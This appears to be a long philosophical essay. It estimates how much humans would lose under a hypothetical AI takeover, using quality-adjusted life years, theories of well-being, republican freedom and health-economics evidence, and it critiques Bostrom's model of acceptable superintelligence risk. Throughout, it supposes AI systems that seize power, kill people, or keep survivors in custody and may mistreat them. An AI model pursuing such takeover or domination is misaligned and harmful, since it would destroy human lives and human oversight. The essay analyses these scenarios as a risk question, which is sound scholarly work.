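On the deprivation account, being killed is a loss to someone in custody if the weight is above 0 and a benefit if it is below. The weight can be above 0 even if she is unhappy. A year with more boredom and worry than anyone would choose may still be worth living because of a few friends.

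Whether custody is worse than death depends on all her remaining years, and their quality weight may change over time. Suppose the 30-year-old would live ten harsh years at −0.25 and then 35 decent ones at 0.5. The harsh years subtract 2.5 QALYs and the decent ones add 17.5, so she loses 15 if the AI systems kill her at the start, even if she would have spent the first decade wishing they had. If the decent years came first, her total would be highest if she died at 65, before the harsh ones began.

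She also wouldn't know which kind of custody awaited her. If the good kind is worth 0.5 and the bad kind −0.25, with death at 0, custody is worse than death in expectation only when the chance of the bad kind is above two in three. If the bad kind is worth −1, the threshold falls to one in three, and if it is torture, worth −10, to about one in twenty-one. Health economists hardly ever use numbers like −10. In the best-known British scoring of the EQ-5D questionnaire, the worst possible state has a weight of −0.594, but the questionnaire covers illness, not deliberate cruelty. So how bad the worst custody could be matters about as much as how likely it is.

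*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) gives life both before and after superintelligence a positive weight, which leaves out the possibility that life under AI rule would be worse than death. Bostrom remarks that, on his assumptions, the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence might be as high as 100%, since it is far from certain that everyone would die. But survival counts in favour of taking the risk only if the survivors' lives would be worth living.

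### Rich, poor and mistreated

A philosopher argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity. In an online discussion of the argument, a critic objected that "disempowerment" covered two very different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1% of world income but have a high standard of living, and AI systems generally treat them well. In the other, humans are permanently poor and oppressed. The critic thought the comfortable future was acceptable and more or less the default, and the oppressive one much worse and less likely. The philosopher replied that he mainly meant oppression or extinction, though he thought the comfortable future would also matter a great deal.

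A small share of income needn't mean poverty. If AI systems made the world economy a thousand times larger and left people 1% of it, people would have ten times today's total income. The essay *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) compares this to what happened to the descendants of aristocrats, who have lost almost all their institutional power but probably live better than ancestors who could die of smallpox.

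People might not get such a share. According to the essay, a single AI system that held everything would have no incentive to give humans anything unless people had successfully aligned it. People might do better with many AI systems. The systems might respect property rights among themselves, and the human share might be too small to be worth seizing. Some might support humans to show one another that they are cooperative. But if the systems competed fiercely, they would gradually stop spending anything on people.

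The essay also points out that rich societies spend about 30% of GDP on welfare and 0.1% on foreign aid. Both figures measure help that humans give other humans, and the way humans treat animals may be a closer comparison. That treatment varies widely. Some chimpanzees live in protected forests, while others have spent decades in laboratory cages. The same country may have pampered dogs, national parks and factory farms. If AI systems were as inconsistent as humans are, the quality of life in their custody would differ so much that an average weight would describe few people's lives.

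Poor and confined custody might mean a shelter with enough food but little space and little to do. Most of what makes an ordinary year good would be missing, but people could still have conversation, affection and small pleasures. Such a life might well be worth a little more than nothing.

A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that it left out futures worse than everyone's death, in which AI systems obey a few powerful people and large numbers of others live in servitude they can't escape. He was unconvinced by the suggestion that even slightly altruistic rulers would set up "nature preserves" where the powerless could live happily. Human nature contains other slight urges too, he said, and he asked why most of the powerless wouldn't end up under a less kind ruler. Another commenter replied that nobody has an economic reason to keep servants once machines do everything better, and that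 the rich may be mostly selfish rather than sadistic. But the wish to feel socially dominant could motivate mistreatment even if nobody needed the labour.

Part of this warning about human rulers also applies to AI systems that had seized power for themselves, though they might have no interest in status. If a slight motive is enough for AI systems to spare people, because sparing them takes almost no resources, a slight motive is also enough to use people for experiments, or to make them act out some distorted version of what developers trained the systems to want. Sparing people and using them in these ways both depend on the AI systems having goals that involve humans. Most goals they might have don't, and nobody knows how many of those that do would be good for the people involved.

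### What lost power costs on three theories of well-being

If the custody is comfortable, what the 30-year-old has lost depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sorted the answers into hedonist, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories, and philosophers still use that division.

Hedonists think that only the quality of a person's experience determines how good her life is for her. On this view, losing power is bad for her only if it makes her experience worse, for example by making her frightened, humiliated or bored. If the AI systems cured her illnesses and ended her commute, she might enjoy life more than before, and a hedonist would have to say that the takeover had been good for her. Many people reject hedonism because of cases like this. Robert Nozick asked whether we would plug into a machine that gave us any experiences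 we liked while we floated in a tank. He expected us to refuse, because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

For a desire theorist, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Someone who mostly wants a garden, a happy marriage and good football might lose very little if an AI kept her comfortable, while someone who has worked all her life for democracy would lose a great deal. Other people would like humanity to govern itself but have never done anything about it. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train and hoping that he recovers from his illness. If he does recover but we never hear of it, our own lives hardly seem to go better. A theory can avoid counting such desires by including only those about one's own life. It would then count the lifelong democrat's loss in full, but may ignore the wishes of people who never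 acted on them.

People also stop wanting what they can't have. If survivors ceased to care about freedom, their quality weight would rise under a simple desire theory even if the AI systems treated them the same. Desire theorists usually answer that only the desires a person would have if she were well informed count, or that her preferences about her life as a whole count for more. Parfit illustrates the second answer with an offer to make someone addicted to a harmless drug and then supply it every morning. Anyone who accepted would satisfy a strong desire every day, but most of us would decline.

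Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. These usually include relationships, achievement, knowledge and autonomy, meaning control over one's own life. On this view, a person kept in comfortable custody loses something even if she is content, and how much she loses depends on which goods are on the list.

The weights below are illustrative assumptions. On the list, enjoyment makes up 0.4 of the value of an ordinary year, and relationships, achievement with knowledge, and autonomy make up 0.2 each. In rich custody, enjoyment rises by half and relationships survive, but half of achievement and all autonomy disappear. In poor custody, enjoyment and relationships fall by half and the rest disappears. Mistreatment means as much suffering as an ordinary year has enjoyment.

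| Custody | Enjoyment | Relationships | Achievement and knowledge | Autonomy | Weight on the list | Weight for a hedonist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, well treated | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Poor, confined | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Mistreated | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −1 |

On an objective-list theory, a 30-year-old who lives 45 years in rich custody loses 4.5 QALYs from the takeover, while on hedonism she gains 22.5. On both theories, being killed instead would be a large loss to her, of 40.5 QALYs on the objective list and 67.5 on hedonism. If she were mistreated, both theories imply that death would be better for her than living on. The objective list rates mistreatment as less bad than hedonism does only because enjoyment makes up less than half of the list's weight. An objective-list theorist might reasonably count pain for more than the same amount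 of pleasure, which would make mistreatment worse on the list.

Adding up the goods also assumes that each keeps its value when another is missing. Some objective-list theorists would deny this and say that pleasures and friendships have no value in a life that somebody else controls. Even the best life in custody would then have a weight of 0, and killing a healthy, contented captive would take nothing from her. That is very hard to believe. Political prisoners and people born into slavery are deprived of something very important, but hardly anyone thinks that their friendships and pleasures are worthless.

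Part of the loss in achievement may not depend on who rules. If machines do science and build houses better than people can, a researcher's work may seem pointless even if the machines obey her. The weights compare custody with an ordinary life today, so they include this loss in the harm from the takeover.

### Living at a kind master's mercy

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster for human freedom even if the owners were kind. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests and opinions of the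 people it affects. A slave whose master always lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind.

Sparrow argues that a superintelligence ruling over us would be a dictator even if it interfered only for our good. Laws are compatible with citizens' freedom because citizens can contest them and, in the last resort, overthrow the government, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Giving it benevolent goals wouldn't help, because domination depends on what a ruler is able to do, whatever its goals. People would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and he fears that its fixed idea of our interests would come to differ from our own.

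Under Pettit's "eyeball test", free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. People who lived by an AI system's permission would have reason to flatter it, as dogs try to please their owners. They might fear that it would stop treating them well, and they would find it hard to make plans without worrying about how it would respond.

Fear and thwarted plans make a life worse on any theory of well-being. According to the republican argument, being at somebody's mercy is bad even for a person who never thinks about it. A hedonist will reject that, but an objective-list theorist can accept it by counting freedom from domination as part of autonomy. Even if the republican argument is right, a life under AI rule could still be worth living. Sparrow argues against building superintelligence, but he allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become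 an AI's pets, and having death as the only alternative looks like one of them.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also give us reason to hope that God doesn't exist. God could interfere in our lives whenever he chose, and we couldn't remove him from power or look him in the eye as equals. Luck thinks anyone who wants there to be a God should reject part of the argument. He suggests that instead of wanting to be as free as possible, we should want as much freedom as is compatible with there being something that can step in when it is right to do so. In his example, a decadent and frightened humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it. A friendly AI that can overrule people stops the attack, and Luck thinks this future is better than one in which the AI can't overrule them.

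Luck admits that it isn't better for humanity's own interests at that time. So the example supports the claim that domination is sometimes justified, but leaves open whether it makes the dominated person's life worse. His comparison with parents is more useful here. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because without this power children would lose the care and intimacy they need. Children do lead good lives under people who could overrule them at any time, but they are less able than adults to look after themselves, and their parents' power over them ends when they grow up. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler, and a system that had seized power against human wishes seems an even worse candidate.

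Domination can also be more or less intense and cover more or fewer choices, as Pettit allows. AI systems might control all weapons and all of space while rarely interfering with what people do at home, or they might decide whom people marry and when they sleep. The autonomy figure of 0 in the table is too low for the milder arrangement, since someone who chooses her own friends, work and religion still runs most of her life.

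### Having little say already

*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* questions whether losing power would matter much to most people. The typical person today has no influence on the economy, and her vote almost never decides anything. Recommendation algorithms she doesn't understand largely choose what she watches, and nobody asked her whether she wanted smartphones. Yet she is reasonably happy, because she finds meaning in her family, her work and her hobbies. On this argument, it may matter little to her whether the distant decision-makers are humans or AI systems. The essay grants that the change would be very bad for humanity considered as a single agent.

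This is persuasive as a point about disenfranchisement. A woman who has never influenced the course of civilisation can't lose much influence over it, and most people don't aspire to influence it.

But much of the powerlessness in the essay's list isn't domination. When someone loses her job in a recession, no one decided that she should, and no one could have decided to spare her. Rousseau thought that depending on other people's wills damages our freedom in a way that depending on things doesn't. Depending on AI systems that plan, make choices and could decide to evict her is more like depending on a landlord's will than on the weather.

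She also has more protection than her single vote suggests, because she and millions of others can together remove a government. Governments also need people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, which gives them reasons to treat even powerless citizens decently. Some researchers on gradual disempowerment argue that institutions have served human interests only because they needed human participation. AI systems holding her in custody would need nothing from her. People who are content today with little personal power have rulers who still depend on people like them, so their contentment doesn't show how they would feel, or how rulers would treat them, once that dependence had ended.

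The essay is also about a gradual handover, whereas a violent takeover would leave survivors with grief and fear that the aristocrats' comfortable descendants never had.

### People who come after us

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine learning that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our peaceful death. Although this wouldn't shorten our lives, Scheffler expects that most of us would be deeply dismayed, and that many activities would come to seem pointless. We would have little reason to look for a cancer cure that would take decades to find, or to improve institutions that were about to vanish. Even reading and listening to music might lose some of their value.

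Some of this dismay would be grief for people we love who would die in the collision. To exclude this grief, Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile but nobody dies early. He thinks our activities would still lose much of their point. He concludes that in some respects it matters more to us that people we will never meet are born than that we survive.

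If Scheffler is right, the quality weight depends partly on whether people in custody can have children, because comfort could not make up for what a last generation would lose. Even if children are born, some projects need successors who are able to continue them. A cook could still pass on her recipes under AI rule, but a constitutional lawyer could hardly pass on her work if AI systems made the laws.

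Harry Frankfurt, in a comment printed in the same book, objects that many things would keep their value without future people, including relief from pain, friendship and music. People enjoy chess games and holidays that leave nothing behind. Scheffler has probably identified one part of a good life, not the basis of all of it. If that part makes up 0.2 of the value of an ordinary year, losing it would take 9 QALYs from the 30-year-old over 45 childless years in custody, and she would still have a lot to lose by being killed.

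The loss Scheffler describes affects only people who know what is coming. It therefore makes life in some kinds of AI custody worse, but it adds nothing to what each person loses in a sudden extinction, unless people can be harmed after they die.

### Evidence from people whose lives became restricted

Nobody has lived under AI rule, but many people have lived through illness and disability that they once dreaded. Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, interviewed 414 patients at four American academic medical centres, along with the relatives or others who would make decisions for them. They asked each patient how much of a year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health instead of their current health. A patient who would give up six months has a quality weight of 0.5, on a scale where excellent health is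 1.

On average, patients valued a year in their current health as much as 9.7 months in excellent health, a weight of 0.81. Only 30.7% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, but 68.6% would give up at most one month of a year in exchange for excellent health. Another 6% would rather live two weeks or less in excellent health than a year in their current health. The people who would make decisions for the patients underestimated their weights by 0.05 on average, and one in five underestimated them by at least 0.25. Survivors who were asked again a year later were willing to give up slightly less time than before.

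On this scale, 1 is a year in excellent health, so the weights aren't directly comparable to those for custody, where 1 is an ordinary year. If an ordinary year is worth 0.9 of a year in excellent health, the patients' average of 0.81 becomes 0.9 on the custody scale. The study included only patients who could be interviewed and understood the task, so it probably missed many of the sickest. Since patients couldn't give up more than the whole year, the method can't produce a weight below 0 or show how many would rather have died.

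The patients' answers may not measure quality of life. They correlated only weakly with how patients rated their own lives (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Someone who rates her life as poor but won't give up a month of it may be showing that a poor life is still well worth having. Or she may fear death, as an Epicurean would suspect, or dislike bargaining with her life.

Other samples give different numbers. *Trading years for perfect health* (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010) used a 2002 national survey of older Americans. Respondents treated ten years in imperfect health as equal to 6.86 years in perfect health, which implies a weight of about 0.69 for a year in imperfect health. The answers varied widely, and people who rated their own health as worse were more willing to give up years.

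According to the Los Angeles Times article *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, Tsevat thinks the patients were reluctant to trade time for better health because people tend to adapt to illness and disability they might once have thought unendurable. His team had earlier asked people with HIV or AIDS a similar question. Many refused to trade, and their answers stayed stable even as the disease progressed.

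Judgements about what is worse than death can change quickly too. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* summarises a study in which researchers asked 50 elderly people twice, 5 to 16 months apart, about hypothetical states of impaired health. Someone might rate a state as worse than death and, six months later, as better than death. People who now say they would rather die than live under AI rule may be sincere, but they could easily be wrong about how they would feel.

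People do not adapt fully to every loss. In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 29 people paralysed in accidents with a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96 and the comparison group at 3.82. The victims were above the middle of the scale but clearly less happy than the comparison group, so the study does not prove that people adapt to anything, though writers often cite it that way. Richard Lucas (2007) used long-running household surveys in Germany and Britain to compare the same people before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little over the following years.

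These findings suggest that a severely restricted life usually has a weight below 1 and well above 0. How far this applies to custody depends on what causes the restriction. Nobody intended the patients' illnesses, and the patients had doctors and families who wanted them to do well. A captive who knows that her captors chose her situation, and killed people she loved, may adapt less. The evidence is most relevant to custody that is comfortable or merely poor, and has almost no bearing on mistreatment. It also matters less on an objective-list theory, which counts the loss of autonomy as a loss even for someone who has gotten used to it.

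### Evidence about control

In a 1976 experiment, Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested what happens when people get more control over their daily lives. They worked with 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. On one floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for their own lives there, and let them choose a plant to look after and an evening to see a film. On the other, he told them that the staff were there to make them happy, and nurses watered the plants. Three weeks later, the residents with more responsibility were more active and reported being happier. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 on that floor had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the other.

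A difference in deaths of that size would arise by chance about one time in eleven, and because each group had only one floor, better nurses on one of them could explain some of it. Richard Schulz ran a similar experiment with 40 residents of a retirement home, in which students came to visit. Residents who chose when the visits happened, or knew when to expect them, did better than the others. But when Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up after the visits had ended, those residents had declined sharply, while the others had not.

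Both experiments were small, and they tested control over plants, films and visitors. AI systems could leave people all of that while ruling the world, so the results are encouraging about the milder kinds of custody. They suggest that a person's quality weight depends much more on her choices at home than on humanity's influence over civilisation. The follow-up, however, suggests that losing control may be worse than never having had it. The 30-year-old and the 80-year-old would remember running their own lives, but the newborn wouldn't, so on a hedonist view the same custody could be better for the newborn than for the adults. On an objective-list view, the newborn might lose the most, because she would never have the autonomy they once enjoyed.

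### What would settle the weight

Theories of well-being hardly disagree about mistreatment. If AI systems made people suffer through most of every day, a hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist would all give such a life a weight below 0. The choice of theory therefore matters less than how likely such treatment is and how bad it would be. Both depend on the AI systems' goals, which nobody can yet predict.

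People who made identical predictions about the survivors' lives in rich custody could still disagree about whether the weight was 0.9 or 1.5 if they differed on whether autonomy is good in itself. The choice between those weights determines whether the takeover harmed the survivors. It matters less to whether killing them would be worse, since both weights are far above 0.

Evidence could help most with poor and confined custody, because its weight is close enough to 0 that a moderate error could change the sign. Researchers could describe the food, company and daily choices in a shelter in detail, then ask people how many years of ordinary life they would accept in place of 45 years there. They could ask long-term prisoners and people who have spent years in refugee camps the same question. If Tsevat's findings are a guide, people who have never been confined will give lower weights than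 those who have.

People living in custody would be the best judges of how good their lives were. But the AI systems holding them could punish complaints or reward gratitude, and might have altered their minds to make them content. People's answers would be useful only if the AI systems let them speak freely, and outsiders might be unable to check this.

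## How much very long lives under AI rule count

How long survivors live could matter more than how well they live. In the running example, a year of long custody is no better than a year of custody for an ordinary span, but long custody lasts 1,400 years. By plain subtraction, it is worth 700 QALYs to the 30-year-old, over fifteen times the 45 QALYs of an ordinary life, but on McMahan's account it may be worth less than an ordinary life. The 1,400 years come from Bostrom's model, which describes what people would gain if superintelligence went well, so the model needs some changes before it applies to custody.

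### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom compares never building superintelligence with launching it immediately, and counts only what people now alive would gain or lose. He thinks the launch is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will eventually die too. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years, because world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, he gives them about 1,400 years, the average if everyone had a healthy 20-year-old's death rate of about 0.07% a year (1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400). About half of people would die within 970 years, and some would live past 5,000.

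Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true when x is below about 97.1%. Bostrom told readers that he had picked the 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. A larger number would hardly change the result, since 14,000 years would raise the limit only to 99.7%. A much smaller one would. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

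The general version allows for differences in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

In the formula, m0 is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), and m1 is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality weight of a year is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. If the yearly chance of dying is constant, the average remaining life is one divided by that chance, so life without the launch is worth q0/m0 on average, and the launch is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. The formula gives the x at which these are equal. If life after the launch were twice as good as before, this limit would rise to 98.6%, and if it were half as good, the limit would fall to 94.3%.

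The limit also rises with age, from 94.8% for the newborn to 96.8% for the 30-year-old and 99.4% for the 80-year-old, who has only nine years to lose. Bostrom therefore expects old and sick people to gain more from an early launch than young and healthy ones.

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r), where r is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best moment is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) uses the same kind of condition but treats the productivity of safety research as unknown.

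The nine-year wait is probably too short, even for someone who accepts Bostrom's aims. In his model, 2.5% of people die every year, or about 205 million. The real number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.76%, because most deaths come late in life. Fewer people would therefore die during a short delay than the model implies. Putting 0.76% in the formula gives a wait of 28 years, until the risk is about 12%. That is too long, because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, so the best wait is somewhere between nine and 28 years. The 97.1% limit for launching now or never doesn't change, since it depends only on the average years people have left.

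### If some people survive a failed launch

These limits treat a failed launch as human extinction. Bostrom allows that they could be higher if some people survived, but he doesn't calculate how much higher. Let V be the average number of QALYs that a failed launch leaves each person, counting zero for those who die. Launching is then better on average for people now alive if

(1 − x) × 1,400 + x × V > 40

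which means that x must be below 1,360 ÷ (1,400 − V). The table assumes that half of all people survive a failed launch.

| Life of the half who survive | V | Highest tolerable risk of a failed launch |
|---|---|---|
| No survivors, for comparison | 0 | 97.1% |
| 40 years at weight 0.5 | 10 | 97.8% |
| 1,400 years at weight 0.5 | 350 | any risk |
| 40 years at weight −0.25 | −5 | 96.8% |
| 1,400 years at weight −0.25 | −175 | 86.3% |

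If survivors live under AI rule only for an ordinary lifespan, the tolerable risk barely changes, and would reach only 98.6% even if everybody survived. It reaches 100% when a failed launch leaves people with more than 40 QALYs on average, because failure is then better for them than having no superintelligence. If survivors live 1,400 years at half quality, that happens when more than about 6% of people survive. An AI takeover that killed nine people in ten would then count as an improvement on the present, because the survivors' extra years would more than make up for the deaths in the total.

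Few people would accept that conclusion. One problem is that V is an average, which doesn't show that nearly all the gains go to a small minority. Another is the assumption that custody would last. The AI systems would have to keep medicine working for their captives, and keep wanting to, for over a thousand years. If there were a 1% chance each year that they stopped and let the captives die, the average length of custody would fall from 1,400 years to about 93. At a weight of 0.5, that is 47 QALYs, about the same as the 30-year-old's ordinary life.

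Longer lives make bad custody worse in the same way. If the half who survived spent 1,400 years at a weight of −10, the value used for torture in the discussion of quality, the limit would fall to about 16%. An AI that could stop people ageing could also stop them from escaping by dying.

### Discounting, diminishing returns and a full life

So far each year has counted the same whenever it comes. Some people care less about what happens to them later, even when they are sure to be alive for it, which economists call pure time preference. Bostrom models it with discount rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5% a year. At 3%, an average of 1,400 more years is worth about 33 present years and an average of 40 is worth about 18, so the risk limit when the choice is to launch now or never drops from 97% to 44%. The limit is 61% at a 1.5% rate and 32% at a 5% rate.

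Discounting usually favours a later launch, because it gives much less weight to distant centuries but only slightly less to the risk of dying soon. Bostrom points out that it can instead favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer, because an impatient person would want that better life sooner.

He also considers diminishing returns to length. Few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining life and tails kills them at once. He models this with a standard utility function in which a life's value is proportional to its QALYs raised to the power 1 − γ. Estimates from health economics put γ between about 0.15 and 0.35, and he mostly uses 0.26. Someone with that γ would refuse the coin flip unless heads made her remaining life at least 2.55 times as long. In Bostrom's first comparison, with no discounting, she would accept a risk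 of up to 93% instead of 97%.

Diminishing returns of this kind can affect choices between gambles, but they can't reverse the order of two certain outcomes, because more QALYs are always worth at least a little more. For the 30-year-old, long custody is still better than an ordinary life, by a factor of about 7.6 instead of 15.6. Time preference can reverse the order. At a 3% annual discount rate, an average of 1,400 years at half quality is worth about 16 QALYs, and an average of 40 ordinary years is worth about 18.

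A more radical view is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" stance, on which it is unfortunate to die before about 70, but living far beyond 70 adds little. If years after 70 count for nothing, long custody would be worse than an ordinary life for the 30-year-old. Her 40 years until 70 would be worth 20 QALYs in custody, at half quality, against 40 in an ordinary life. The 80-year-old would lose nothing if the AI systems killed her, whatever life they would otherwise have given her.

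Bostrom rejects the full-cup view. He thinks people find it plausible because old age now tends to bring illness, loneliness and a bleak future. If medicine restored people's youth and their friends and family were still with them, he sees no reason why years should stop being valuable after the seventieth. He adds that even now, very old people often place a high value on living longer, as Tsevat's hospital patients did.

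This is a good argument that another year of life isn't worthless just because someone has already lived many. It is a weaker argument for valuing centuries in custody, because the centuries Bostrom describes include companions and a world that keeps getting richer and more interesting, and captives might have neither.

*Life Extension and the Badness of Death* (Mosakas 2025) applies the deprivation account to life extension and concludes that more years are generally desirable for people whose lives are worth living. The bioethicist Leon Kass argued that life extension would add little happiness and would weaken aspiration, love and the sense that life has meaning. Mosakas finds these objections generally unpersuasive and thinks the more serious difficulties are practical, such as unfair access.

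Kass's worry has more force in custody, where people might have little to aspire to. It also matters for plain subtraction, which relies heavily on a steady quality weight. If the weight began at 0.5 and fell by 1% of its current value each year, 1,400 years would come to 50 QALYs instead of 700. If it fell by a little over 1.1% a year, long custody would be worth no more than the 30-year-old's ordinary life.

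### Häggström and other critics

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says that Bostrom's paper came as a shock because Bostrom had been a leading advocate of reducing extinction risk. He objects to the paper's exclusive focus on people alive today. Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one perspective implies, and Häggström calls this a "motte-and-bailey", the tactic of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged.

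Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. Replying to readers, he said the person-affecting stance might be one component of a more plausible view, and that it is worth finding out what each component implies. This is a fair defence of the calculation. But the paper's memorable lines, such as the comparison with surgery, omit the qualification, so a policymaker could easily remember the 97% and forget which interests the calculation leaves out.

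Häggström's next objection does concern the interests of people now alive. Bostrom measures how well their lives would go and pays little attention to what they want. Häggström expects that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but the guess seems reasonable. Under Bostrom's utility function, someone who refused a 1% risk would have to think that 1,400 years were worth at most about 1% more than 40. Some people may think that. Others probably refuse for reasons the function leaves out. They may not want to gamble with their children's lives, or they may care whether humanity continues.

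Bostrom considers people's concern for others who are alive now. The old may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but the young may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, and he thinks the two roughly cancel. As Häggström notes, this leaves out concern for people who don't exist yet. On a desire theory of well-being, a living person's wish for humanity to go on could be part of her own good, at least if she had built her life around it. So it isn't obvious that a person-affecting calculation can ignore that wish.

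Finally, Häggström objects that the paper contains nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone takes such a risk, though he doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban. This objection holds even if Bostrom's arithmetic is right, just as a surgeon may not operate on a patient who has refused, however good the odds.

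Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could also be read as the expected share of people who die. One reader of his paper therefore asked about a deal that kills 97% of people now and gives the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. In the simplest model, this is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets such a life. The reader thought almost everyone would find the deal horrible, and that Bostrom's gamble was worse still because it might leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom answered that the simplest model shows when a launch raises life expectancy, not whether the risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the reader's deal has far more unequal results.

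He could also have said that a measure of how much people lose was never meant to settle whether anybody may kill them. But this reply limits the use of the model, because developers who knowingly launched a system with a 97% chance of killing everyone would also be imposing that risk on people who hadn't agreed to it.

Bostrom considers the possibility that other medicine cuts the death rate, and he accepts that this could make a much longer wait worthwhile. But several readers complained that he treats superintelligence as the only escape from ageing, and they wanted him to estimate how likely such medicine is and include it in the main comparison. If people could expect to live 200 years without superintelligence, the highest risk worth accepting in a now-or-never launch would fall from 97% to 86%. If ordinary medicine could provide the full 1,400 years at the same quality, no risk would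 be worth taking for the sake of longer life.

### The 30-year-old on the two accounts

The choice between plain subtraction and McMahan's time-relative interest account matters more for long custody than for anything else in the running example. With ties fading by 2% a year, the 30-year-old's ordinary 45 years are worth 29.7 to her now. A life of 1,400 years is worth almost exactly 50, which is the limit for a life of any length, and half quality reduces that to 25. So on McMahan's account she does slightly better with an ordinary life than with 1,400 years in custody, while by plain subtraction she does far better in custody.

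By plain subtraction, the two lives would be equally good for her if life in custody had a quality weight of 0.03. On that method, almost any custody that is better than nothing beats an ordinary life, provided it lasts. If ties fade at 2% a year, the weight rises to 0.59.

| Fading per year | Ordinary life | 1,400 years at weight 0.5 | Weight at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain subtraction) | 45 | 700 | 0.03 |
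| 0.5% | 40.3 | 99.9 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 36.2 | 50 | 0.36 |
| 2% | 29.7 | 25 | 0.59 |
| 5% | 17.9 | 10 | 0.89 |

Life in custody at half quality is worth more than an ordinary life if a person's connection to their future self fades by less than about 1.5% a year. McMahan's remark that a man of 60 is strongly connected to himself at 80 would fit a rate of 1% at least as well as 2%, so his account doesn't clearly favour the ordinary life.

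The result also depends on ties fading all the way to nothing, which they might not. A woman of 900 may remember nothing of being 30, but she would have the same continuously conscious brain, and perhaps the same temperament. Suppose the tie fades at 2% a year to some minimum and then stays there. A minimum of just under 0.01 is enough to make long custody as good for her as ordinary life, because it applies to so many distant years. If the minimum is 0.1, long custody is worth about 87. McMahan thinks that bare continuity of consciousness gives someone little or no reason to care about distant benefits. Over 1,400 years, whether that reason is small or absent makes a large difference to the result.

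The accounts agree that the 80-year-old does better in long custody, by 700 to 9 on plain subtraction and by 25 to 8.2 when ties fade at 2%. They disagree about the newborn, whose starting tie is 0.1, as they do about the 30-year-old. For the newborn, long custody is worth 700 against 73 on plain subtraction, but 2.5 against 3.8 when ties fade.

On both accounts, the 30-year-old loses more by being killed after a takeover if the AI systems would otherwise have kept her alive for centuries. Her loss rises from 22.5 to 700 by plain subtraction, and from 14.8 to 25 on McMahan's account. On McMahan's account, she then loses 4.7 of the 29.7 through the takeover and the other 25 by being killed, so even someone who gives little weight to distant years should think that killing her would be worse than taking away her power.

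### The interests she would form later

McMahan's figures give what long custody is worth to her at 30, and they change as she gets older. At 41, when she has 34 ordinary years left, an ordinary life is worth 24.7 to her and long custody is still worth 25. From then on custody would be the better choice for her, by a margin that grows every year. At 74 she would be comparing one more ordinary year with 1,400 in custody. If she were still in custody at 400, her interest in the next fifty years would be as strong as her interest in the next fifty is now. It seems odd to judge her whole life by what she cares about at 30 when nearly all of it comes later.

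McMahan does think that future interests count. In *The Ethics of Killing* he considers an injury to a fetus that will disable the adult it becomes. The fetus has hardly any interest in avoiding the injury, but the adult will have a strong one, and McMahan says we must judge an act by its effects on all interests, present or future. Joel Feinberg gives a simpler example, in which someone hides a bomb in a new school and sets it to go off in thirty years. The children it will injure don't exist yet, but the bomber still wrongs them.

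In McMahan's view, killing is different because it stops the later interests from ever existing. If the AI systems kill the 30-year-old, they frustrate only the interest she has when she dies, so she loses 25.

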